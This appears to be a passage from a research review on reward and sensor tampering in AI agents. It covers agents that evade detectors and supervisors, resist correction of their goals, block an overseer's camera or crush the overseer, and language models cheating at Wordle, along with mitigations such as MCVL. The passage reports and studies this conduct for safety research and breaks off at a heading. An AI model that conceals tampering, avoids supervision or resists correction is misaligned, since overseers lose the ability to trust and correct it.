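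Catching more than half of all tampering doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5, tampering earns 1, and being caught subtracts 2. The overseer catches crude tampering 90% of the time and subtle tampering 10% of the time, so crude tampering earns −0.8 on average and subtle tampering earns 0.8. If the model tries both equally often, tampering averages 0 and looks worse than honest work. But a model that can tell the two apart will drop the crude kind and keep the subtle one. As Cotra says, overseers find the obvious cases and miss the ones that would take a deeper audit.

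The overseer would have to catch more than a quarter of the subtle tampering to make honest work the better option for the agent. Detection can be good enough in practice. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against a lie detector reduced deception under certain conditions, including that the detector caught a large share of the lies.

Through this selection, a trial-and-error learner can learn to tamper subtly without planning ahead or modeling its overseer, as the agent in the apple-collecting world did when it learned to evade the tampering detector.

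A penalty might also teach the model a more general lesson, either to be honest or to be more careful and patient and deceive only when nobody is likely to notice. Developers would see the same improvement in both cases. Cotra worries that it may be easier for training to change how far ahead a model thinks than to change its willingness to deceive. If so, penalizing crude tampering would give the model the foresight it needs to conceal its tampering.

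One reason to expect honesty instead is that "don't tamper" is a simpler rule than "don't tamper unless nobody will notice". A model that was penalized for tampering in many different settings might well learn the simpler rule. But any tampering the overseer misses earns reward, which pushes the model away from that rule. Cotra treats the outcome as an empirical question on which people have different intuitions.

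Developers who find tampering could stop and investigate instead of penalizing it and continuing to train. They could also keep some of their checks out of training, so that training never rewards the model for evading them. But a model that plans far enough ahead to predict the investigation would still have a reason to evade those checks.

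## Agents that foresee changes to their own goals

When an agent predicts what it will do in 20 steps, it can either assume that it will still have its current goal or predict that further training, a correction by its overseer or its own tampering will have changed that goal by then.

An agent can plan many steps ahead without predicting changes to its own goals. For example, a chess program can search 30 moves deep while assuming that it will keep trying to win. If its next action will make it stop trying, searching 60 moves deep only applies the mistaken assumption to more moves. A program that searches just two moves deep but predicts the change may choose better.

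### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own goals. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and chooses the utility function it will have from the next step on. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent can keep its present function or switch to another without penalty. Real agents have less freedom, but if an agent that can rewrite itself at will has no reason to do so, a more limited agent has none either.

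The paper compares three ways to calculate the value of an action:

hedonistic: u_next(h) + γ × V(h, current policy)

ignorant: u_now(h) + γ × V(h, current policy)

realistic: u_now(h) + γ × V(h, next policy)

Here h is the history after the action, u_now is the utility function the agent has when it chooses, and u_next is the one it will have afterwards. V is the expected value of all later steps if the policy in brackets chooses the actions.

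A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present function, but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now even if it rewrites itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that it will act on the new goal after a rewrite.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug, the program also accepts a command that makes the agent's utility function always return 1. Suppose the game has two steps left. At the first step, the agent makes a routine move and can also enter the command. At the second, it can play a strong move that wins with probability 0.8 or a weak one that wins with probability 0.2. A win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no preference between the two moves, so suppose it picks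 one at random and wins half the time.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of entering the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Enter the command |
| Ignorant | 0.72 | 0.72 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Keep its goal |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it will then score every position as perfect. The ignorant agent sees no difference between entering it and not, because it expects to play the strong move either way. The realistic agent predicts that it would play worse afterwards, and it still counts that as a loss.

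Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility of 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can be worth. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how the agent rewrites itself, so it may wreck its own program by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that are also optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

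The realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. This is an advantage over penalizing every change, because a designer would find it hard to list the acceptable ones. Hibbard had already proved that the realistic agent has an optimal policy that leaves its goals alone. The ignorant agent has one too, but it also has harmful optimal policies. The 2016 result is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent.

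Everitt and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the program that reports who won. Suppose the agent could use the first step to make that program report a win at the second. If its goal is to receive reward, this is worth 0.9 and honest play is worth 0.72, so even the realistic agent alters the program. It keeps its goal throughout, and the false report satisfies that goal. Realistic foresight therefore removes a reason for reward function tampering, but a sensor-scored agent with this foresight can still tamper with its sensor. To remove the reason for sensor tampering, the agent also needs a utility function defined on its model of the world.

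### Agents that make small mistakes

The result for realistic agents also assumes that they plan perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility. If such an agent can't rewrite itself, its shortfall stays within ε. If it can, the expected shortfall at step t can grow to

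ε / γ^(t − 1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which means losing everything.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the start, so the agent may accept a rewrite that does great damage later if the discounted loss is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent could be losing everything by step 67 if γ = 0.9, or by step 918 if γ = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore keeps its original goals for longer in the worst case.

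These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself freely and that nobody corrects, so we can't infer from them how fast a typical agent would deteriorate. Tětek and colleagues also find that some imperfections are less dangerous. If the agent plans perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too low a discount factor, its shortfall doesn't grow over time, because it still protects its goals as it understands them.

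Tětek and colleagues note that for perfect planners, the 2016 results hold at any planning horizon and discount factor. But the realistic agent protects only the future outcomes that it includes when it values its options. If it counted only the first step in the chess example, it would value both options at 0 and might enter the command. A hedonistic agent gains 1 at the first step, so it enters the command however short its horizon is.

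### Judging by the current reward function

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent with a reward function that can change. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. If the agent can change Θₜ, it can increase this sum without improving the state. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization instead maximizes

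Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

where k is the time at which it chooses. It scores every future state by the reward function it has now. For example, if a cleaning robot could rewrite its reward function to give 100 for a dirty floor, a standard agent would predict a reward of 100 per step. The other agent would predict a dirty floor and score it at 0.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite is beneficial. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model-based agent could apply it. The agent simulates the states each policy would probably lead to, then scores them with its current or initial reward function.

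The agent still has to predict how its later actions will be chosen, and the two agents from the rocks-and-diamonds grid do this differently. The 2021 paper calls the one that avoided the user "TI-considering", because it accounts for later changes to its reward function, and the one that accepted correction "TI-ignoring", because it doesn't. TI stands for time inconsistency, the change in an agent's preferences from one step to the next.

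The considering agent plans backward. For the last step, it works out what an agent with each possible reward function would do in each state. It then uses those answers to plan the step before, and so on back to the present. The ignoring agent looks for the policy that scores best by its current reward function. This takes less computation, but the agent's behavior may be inconsistent. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

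Both agents can still have a reason to change the reward function if it affects the world in other ways. For example, if other agents could read the function, an agent might rewrite it to show that it was willing to cooperate. A considering agent might also change its function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real situations often won't fully satisfy the assumptions that exclude such cases.

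### The cost of protecting a goal

The considering agent treats a legitimate correction like any other change to its reward function. Suppose a robot's reward function contains a mistake, which the overseer will correct if the robot meets him in the corridor. Measured by its current reward function, the robot would receive 0.5 less reward per step after the correction, and a detour to avoid the overseer would reduce its total reward by 4. A considering robot takes the detour if it plans more than 8 steps ahead. An ignoring robot never does, because it expects to behave the same way whether or not it meets the overseer.

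A considering robot that plans further ahead therefore counts more of the harm that would follow from rewriting its reward function, so it has more reason to leave the function alone. It also counts more of the loss from a correction, so it has more reason to prevent one. The 2016 paper adds that a realistic agent designed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself so that it stops learning, and may stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

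The ignoring agent accepts correction, but it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. For example, it has no reason to avoid a parameter tile that lies on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

Developers may also make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes what agents learn when something, such as a supervisor, changes their actions. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 if nobody interferes, but half the time a supervisor overrides its next action, which reduces the value to 4. A longer route without a supervisor is worth 8.

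Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, values a state by the best action available there, so it values the short route at 10 and the robot takes it. Sarsa, a related method, can use the action that the robot actually performed. It then values the short route at 7, and the robot learns to avoid the supervisor. Both methods can use the same discount factor, so being far-sighted doesn't determine which route the robot learns to take.

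Another version of Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it performed, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favor those with the highest total reward, can learn to avoid supervisors and to avoid triggering their interventions. For example, if a supervisor inspects each policy before letting it act, evolution strategies may favor a policy that only looks harmless. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

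### Planning for corrections without resisting them

An agent can expect its reward function to change and still have no reason to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a "direct learning" agent, which treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Avoiding the user wouldn't change the intended reward function, but would make the agent less likely to learn what it is.

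Suppose this agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It earns 1 per step for gathering the right objects and −1 for gathering the wrong ones. If it guesses, it expects to earn 0. If it first spends two steps visiting the user, it expects to earn 1 on every later step. It visits the user whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, so in this case planning further ahead leads it to seek correction.

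A "counterfactual" agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Its actual actions can't change what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user.

Both designs can still go wrong. An agent that values information might interrogate the user to get it. The direct learner may also dismiss a valid correction if its designers made wrong assumptions about how corrections relate to what the user wants. The counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining these designs with the ignoring agent, so that users can still change how the agent learns its reward function if the learning goes wrong.

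### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a working training method. The method, MCVL for short, applies to agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. An experience records a state, the agent's action, the reward it received and the state that followed. One experience with a large false reward can gradually change what such an agent values, so MCVL treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's goals:

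1. The agent first trains on experiences that contain no reward hacking. It learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow.
2. When a new experience arrives, the agent compares the reward with the model's prediction. If the two nearly match, it stores the experience without further checks.
3. If they don't match, the agent makes two copies of itself. It trains one on its stored experiences and the other on the same experiences plus the new one, with the same number of updates for each.
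4. It simulates how both copies would behave from the same starting states and scores the behavior with its present reward model and value function.
5. It stores the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

For a simulation of n steps, the score is

R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ,

where each R̂ is a reward predicted by the model, and Q̂ₙ is the value function's estimate of everything after the simulation ends.

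Training the copies predicts how the agent would change, and simulating them predicts what the changed agent would do. The researchers could therefore separately vary how far ahead each prediction extended, by changing the number of training updates or the number of simulated steps.

They tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, each with a way to earn unintended reward:

| Task | Source of unintended reward |
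|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that gives 5 but leads the agent to move a box down instead of up |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut through a forbidden cell, which costs the agent reward only if a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes everything look like watered tomatoes |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | A bonus of 50 for keeping the arm's tip in a small region for 15 steps |
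| Ant, a walking robot | A sensor fault that adds reward for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | A sensor fault that adds reward for running fast with its front end low |

Opryshko and colleagues ran MCVL with ten random seeds on each task and compared it with three other agents. The first used the same learning algorithm without the check. The second, an "oracle", learned from the intended reward, which MCVL never received. The third, a "frozen" agent, stopped learning after the initial training.

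The agents without the check learned to exploit the unintended rewards. MCVL agents performed about as well as the oracle on the intended goal in all seven tasks, although they averaged slightly lower in HalfCheetah. The frozen agent did much worse than the MCVL agents on the robot tasks, so the MCVL agents had kept learning useful behavior. In a version of Box Moving where the agent could collect the extra 5 and still move the box up, MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy.

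A simpler method did nearly as well in most tasks. It froze only the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the model's predictions in place of the observed rewards. This agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, but in Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. The full check seems to matter most when the initial data leave errors in the reward model that the agent can exploit.

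The researchers also tried storing rejected experiences with a large penalty instead of discarding them. This worked less well, because the penalties also discouraged the simulated copies from learning the bad behavior, so the check had less to detect.

### How accurate the check is, and how far it looks

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score of each copy is within ε of its true expected return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. This holds because the difference between the two scores can be wrong by at most 2ε.

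When the simulation uses the true rules of the environment and enough runs to average out chance, the error is at most

ε = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q is the largest error in the value function. With γ = 0.95, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 1, a simulation of 5 steps gives 2ε = 1.64, and one of 30 steps gives 0.74. Looking further ahead helps here because the agent relies more on its reward model and less on its rougher estimate of the distant future. If the reward model were the weaker part, a longer simulation could make the bound worse. The guarantee also says nothing about whether training will produce a small ε.

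In early experiments, the check could fail if the simulation was too short. An honest policy sometimes had to cross several states with low reward before reaching one with high reward, so a hacking policy that stayed in place scored higher over the short simulation. Simulating more steps solved the problem.

How long the copies were trained also mattered. In Box Moving, the researchers compared forecasts of 0, 100, 300 and 500 training updates. With too few updates, some harmful experiences passed the check and the agent still learned to exploit the extra reward, though more slowly. Comparing the agent before and after each update didn't reliably prevent hacking either, because one update barely changes behavior, and by the time behavior does change, the agent's values already favor the new behavior. These tests support the idea that an agent needs to predict its own changes well in advance,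 but Box Moving is a very simple world.

### A bucket that fools the agent

In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, which dry out at random. If it steps into a bucket, it sees every tomato as watered and receives reward as if they all were. This is the clearest case of sensor tampering among the four grid worlds.

MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes had really been watered. To score a copy of itself that has learned to stand in the bucket, the agent has to simulate what happens there. If its model predicts what the agent will see, the simulation shows watered tomatoes everywhere. The reward model has learned that watered tomatoes bring reward, so the copy gets a high score and the agent keeps the experience. With the model the researchers supplied, the copy scored badly and the agent rejected the experience.

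Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. But the agent didn't work out for itself that the bucket was deceptive. An agent with the same values that trained its copies for as long and simulated as many steps could still have accepted the bucket if it had used the other model.

In all the main experiments, the simulations used the true rules for how the world changes. The researchers tested a learned model only in Box Moving, where the agent still avoided the hack and matched the oracle. This result is encouraging, but Box Moving has no bucket that makes false observations look real.

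### Clean data to start from

MCVL also needs initial data without reward hacking, because otherwise its current values may already favor the hack. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in safe versions that removed the source of unintended reward or, in Absent Supervisor, kept the supervisor present at all times. For the robots, they used random actions, which were very unlikely to trigger the bonuses.

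A small amount of initial training data could be enough. In Box Moving, some runs avoided hacking after 100 steps of initial training, and all did after 300. Without any initial training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent. The check also became less reliable when the real task looked different from the initial data. In Absent Supervisor, showing the agent ten supervisors instead of one changed only what it saw, but made the reward model's predictions much less accurate.

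Clean data doesn't help if the intended reward itself contains a mistake. In the boat-racing game, for example, an agent that had learned to value the points it got from circling would have no reason to reject more of them. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor starting evaluation can entrench bad preferences. If an overseer later corrected the reward, the new rewards would conflict with the agent's model, and the check might discard the experiences that would have taught the agent the right goal.

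## What a planner must know about its sensor

Searching more steps ahead helps a robot tamper only if its model includes the sensor and the effects of interfering with it. Take the robot from the three-plan example. It can work honestly, tamper crudely until the overseer finds out after four steps, or spend ten steps preparing and then tamper undetected. Its choice depends on both its planning depth and what its model covers:

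| What the model includes | 5 steps ahead | 15 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | Honest work | Honest work | Honest work |
| The task and the sensor | Crude tampering | Crude tampering | Crude tampering |
| The task, the sensor and the overseer | Crude tampering | Honest work | Honest work |
| All of these, and a way to avoid discovery | Crude tampering | Honest work | Concealed tampering |

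Planning depth makes no difference to tampering until the robot's model includes the overseer. Without the overseer in its model, a robot that knows about the sensor expects tampering to earn a reward of 1 at every step, and a robot that doesn't know about the sensor never considers tampering. Once the model includes the overseer, a robot that plans 40 steps ahead tampers and conceals it if the model also includes a way to hide, and works honestly otherwise.

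Armstrong made a similar point about the robot that blocks a camera. He listed five pieces of knowledge that the robot's model could contain. Without the first, the robot can't do anything. If it lacks any of the other four, it pushes in one block and the overseer switches it off. It blocks the camera only if it has all five and enough computing power.

The tampering plan depends on five facts: the robot can push blocks, the overseer switches it off on seeing a block go into the hole, it can't deliver any more blocks once it is off, the overseer sees only through the camera, and a block in the bottom row hides the hole from the camera. A robot that knows nothing about the overseer expects to deliver all six blocks but delivers only one. A robot that knows about the overseer but not about the camera's limits expects to deliver one, and does. The two robots behave much the same, so an observer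 can't easily tell which fact either one is missing.

Armstrong also considered an overseer that runs the robot's program to predict what it will do. The overseer may be unable to predict the robot once the robot can run the overseer's program too, because two programs that simulate each other usually never reach an answer.

### Finding tampering without trying it

In *AI Risk Demos*, Gwern proposes giving the robot Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves in a model, spends more effort on the promising ones, and uses the results to choose the next move. In his example, the overseer stands in a far corner of the grid, and the robot can crush it and then push in boxes without interference.

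Gwern describes what the robot would do as its model improves. At first, the overseer is just an object in the model, and the robot gains nothing by crushing it. The robot expects the episode to end as soon as a box goes in, so it delivers one box as fast as possible and appears safe and useful. Then the robot learns one more fact, that a delivery ends the episode only if the overseer is still there. The best plan is now to crush the overseer and push in every box. The robot can find this plan without having tried any part of it, so its past behavior gives no warning.

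A partial model can also lead to tampering that fails. Gwern imagines an overseer that shuts the robot down if no box has arrived after 10 moves. A robot that doesn't know about this time limit might choose a plan that takes 11 moves to reach the overseer, and it would then fail every time. Gwern notes that this could happen only if the robot isn't penalized for each move, because otherwise it would already take the fastest route.

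A trial-and-error learner must tamper by accident before it can learn to do so on purpose. In Gwern's original layout, the honest solution takes 3 moves and the shortest tampering plan takes 11. A robot choosing randomly among four directions would have a 1 in 64 chance of making those 3 moves in order, but only about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of making those 11. Real learners do much better because they build on partial successes and can use other routes, but an overseer still has a chance to notice their early, accidental tampering.

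Gwern ran the trial-and-error learner but not the tree search, so only the learner's numbers are observations. *AI Risk Demos* reports that the learner gradually learned to tamper after "perhaps 100,000 trials". The earlier write-up, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, gives 30,000 actions, so both figures are rough. Gwern also suggests that a tree search with 1,000 iterations may usually find good strategies while one with 10,000 may usually find the bad one, but those numbers only illustrate the idea. Armstrong's 2017 program does support the general claim, since it worked out how to block the camera using only the rules.

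Language models can also need experience before they find a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, with memory of earlier games. The models could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three did, often only after several games of wins and losses. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

Some agents combine the two approaches by learning through trial and error inside a model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft. It then used reinforcement learning inside the simulation to get better at obtaining diamonds, without playing the real game. If such a simulation included a sensor and an overseer, the agent could make all its early attempts at tampering there, and the real overseer would see only the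 finished strategy.

### Errors in long predictions

Armstrong's robot had the exact rules of its world, but most agents have to learn a model from data, and the model's errors build up over long predictions. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake makes every later step wrong, a 20-step prediction is right about 67% of the time and a 60-step prediction about 30%.

*HaM-World* (2026), a paper on learned models for controlling simulated robots, describes two ways a planner's predictions can go wrong over several steps. The planner predicts further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model. The predicted states may become so alike that the planner can't tell different situations apart. They may also drift away from the training data, where the model's reward estimates are unreliable. A cleaning robot with the first problem might miss a tampering plan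 that would work, because a taped sensor and a clear one look the same to it after enough predicted steps. With the second problem, it might choose a tampering plan that would fail.

A small error in the estimated chance of detection also grows with planning depth. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of discovering the tape at each step, but the chance is only 0.1% in the robot's model. Over 10 steps, the robot expects a 1% chance of discovery, when the true chance is about 10%. Over 100 steps, it expects about 10%, when the true chance is 63%. Overestimating the chance would deter the robot from tampering that it could probably get away with.

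These errors don't average out, because a planner tends to pick the plans its model overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that planning inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors".

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent with a learned model can do better by planning less far ahead than the task requires. They separated the discount factor that defines success, γ*, from the one the planner uses, γ. For an agent that knows the rewards but estimates how the world changes from n observations of each action in each state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from imperfect planning is at most

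R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some rules for how the world changes. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from planning with a flawed model. It grows quickly with γ, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Π also grows, which gives a far-sighted planner more ways to fit its policy to noise in the data. When γ is 0, only the policy with the highest immediate rewards can be optimal, if there are no ties. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

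The researchers tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with γ* = 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 recordings of ten random actions each. With little data, planners with a lower γ tended to do better, and the best γ rose as the data increased.

Jiang and colleagues measured task performance and didn't study tampering. But their result suggests that designers will want agents to plan further ahead as the agents' models improve, so an agent may get a better model of its sensor and a longer planning horizon at about the same time. If designers choose the horizon based on the sensor's readings, the horizon at which tampering begins could look like the best setting.

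A model can also predict the task accurately but tampering poorly. A robot may have cleaned a floor a million times and never touched its sensor, so n is zero for the actions that matter most here. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses the planning horizon separately for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it. Such an agent might plan far ahead when cleaning floors but only a step or two ahead when dealing with its sensor, at least until it had more experience with the sensor.

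Newer learned models still have trouble with long predictions. The model in *HaM-World* cut prediction error to 45% of a strong earlier model's, but that figure covers the range its planner uses, with comparisons reported at 3, 5 and 7 steps. More accurate short-term predictions don't necessarily lead to better long-term plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted a single step was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning, though the versions also differed in how much history they used.

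Relying on these limits to prevent tampering would be risky. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that agents can plan over long periods by using larger units instead of predicting more steps. An agent that plans in subgoals could represent a tampering plan in two steps, such as "block the camera, then deliver the boxes".

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world would rank them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from, and derives a safe horizon within which the agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem. The same theory covers reward hacking, in which the reward is wrong instead of the model. An agent scored by a sensor can have both problems. A safe horizon for the model would keep the agent from expecting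 rewards that never arrive, but it wouldn't stop the agent from tampering when its model correctly predicts that tampering will increase its reward.

### Experiments with learned models

No published experiment appears to vary how far ahead an agent plans with a learned model and measure how often it tampers. The planners in both camera worlds had the exact rules. Opryshko and colleagues' agent avoided the bucket in Tomato Watering only when they supplied the model, and they tried a learned model in just one of their grid worlds.

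*Satisfied, Not Solving* provides the nearest comparison, covering both a planner with exact rules and trial-and-error learners. On a small grid, the planner still reached its goal, and resetting its needs improved its plan by only 0.012 when those needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. In the slow case, the planner stopped tampering once the penalty for each reset exceeded 0.0114.

The trial-and-error agents on the full task did much worse, even by the reward they received. They earned about 0.7 per episode after discounting, while the best plans that solved the task earned at least 1.46. Their actions stayed close to random. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random. Their poor results seem to come more from failing to learn the task than from learning to tamper.

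*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar result with a different reward, which the researchers found by automated search. Adding a free reset cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, and the agents again used the reset less often than chance. Neither paper shows how a learned model or planning depth would affect the result.

A direct test could run Camera Dropbox with some models learned from recordings that include blocked cameras and others learned from recordings that don't. Researchers would have to vary the planning depth separately for each model.

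### Penalizing a plan before the agent acts on it

Designers have a chance to prevent tampering when a planner has to simulate it first. Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 to base reward on the future states an agent anticipates, instead of only on its present state. The current reward function can then give a negative reward to a plan to replace it while the agent is still considering that plan, since it can't penalize the agent once it has been replaced. They compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once addicted, but doesn't want to become an addict.

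The same approach could apply to sensors. In the earlier example, a robot with γ = 0.5 used tape to earn 10 immediately, because the penalty of 20 came three steps later and counted for only 2.5. If the robot's reward function subtracts 20 as soon as the plan includes tape, the plan is worth −10 at any discount factor. The robot has to look far enough ahead to simulate the tampering, but it doesn't have to predict that anyone will discover it.

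The proposal needs a way to recognize tampering in the agent's predictions, which is difficult when the model represents states as long lists of numbers that people can't read. A deeper search also considers more plans, and the penalty fails if it misses even one in which tampering benefits the agent. The penalty can't detect tampering that the model doesn't represent, such as a robot knocking its camera aside while reaching for a shelf. It also doesn't apply to a trial-and-error learner that never forms a plan.

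Amodei and colleagues also suggested the opposite approach, adversarial blinding, in which designers train the agent so that it can't represent how its reward is generated. This should make the reward harder to hack. But an agent that can't represent its sensor can't predict that it is about to tamper with it, so designers can't easily combine blinding with a penalty for plans that interfere with the sensor. Blinding also wouldn't stop a trial-and-error learner from repeating an action that happened to bring reward.

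### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

Even an agent with a perfect model of its sensor needs a reason to want high readings. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training on reward doesn't usually give an agent that reason, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these needn't have anything to do with reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

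Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is thinking about trash when the button goes down, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and put it away. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would train the robot to press the button more and stop putting trash away. Since it cares about trash, it leaves the button alone. On this account, better foresight makes the robot less likely to tamper with the button, much as it leads a realistic agent to protect its goals. Turner therefore suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

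Training selects agents for getting high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that seek red things get as much reward as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have more varied goals.

The robot might still interfere with the button for another reason. Turner quotes a remark by Quintin Pope that the AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. The overseer would then be unable to use the button, even though the robot wasn't seeking reward.

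In a note added in 2023, Turner wrote that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn by trial and error and include PPO. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* fit his argument fairly well, since they learned with PPO and ended up with less than half the reward available.

A planner that simulates possible futures and ranks them by predicted reward can favor tampering with a sensor it has never touched. If it correctly predicts that a taped sensor will report a clean floor, it ranks taping the sensor highly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent with a good model can reason from past situations that brought large rewards to new ones, including tampering. Everitt and colleagues more cautiously say that a standard agent that maximizes observed reward "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

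Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems resemble it. He also distinguishes planners that search directly for reward from ones like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which relies heavily on a learned estimate of how good each position is. If training had taught an agent of the second kind to value clean floors, its estimate might be low for a dirty floor with a taped sensor. Whether planning further ahead makes such an agent more likely to tamper then depends on what training taught it to value, which a deeper search doesn't determine.

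In a 2024 reply to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern further objects that a trial-and-error method can produce an agent that tracks reward on its own. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that receives its past rewards as input may learn a general strategy, so that it switches levers after perhaps five failures without further training. Both networks are trained the same way, but only the second adjusts its behavior to get reward. Gwern adds that, conversely, a planner can train a simpler system that follows habits.

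Training on many different tasks may also favor reward-seeking. Redwood Research points out that a goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a goal specific to one task. In the essay, Turner acknowledges this possibility but answers that training on many tasks also reinforces doing each one.

Turner has since become less confident in his 2022 assumption that an agent would learn to care about other things before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

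## Evidence from language models

A language model that writes code or advises customers also optimizes for a score, and it can often influence the tests, files or people that produce it. Few experiments on these models control the planning horizon. Farquhar and colleagues came close by training copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In two-step training, the reward for the second step also strengthens or weakens what the model did in the first. In one-step training, only a step's own reward affects what the model learns to do in that step. Both versions started from the same model and received the same rewards, so they differed only in the optimization horizon.

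### A model that writes its own tests

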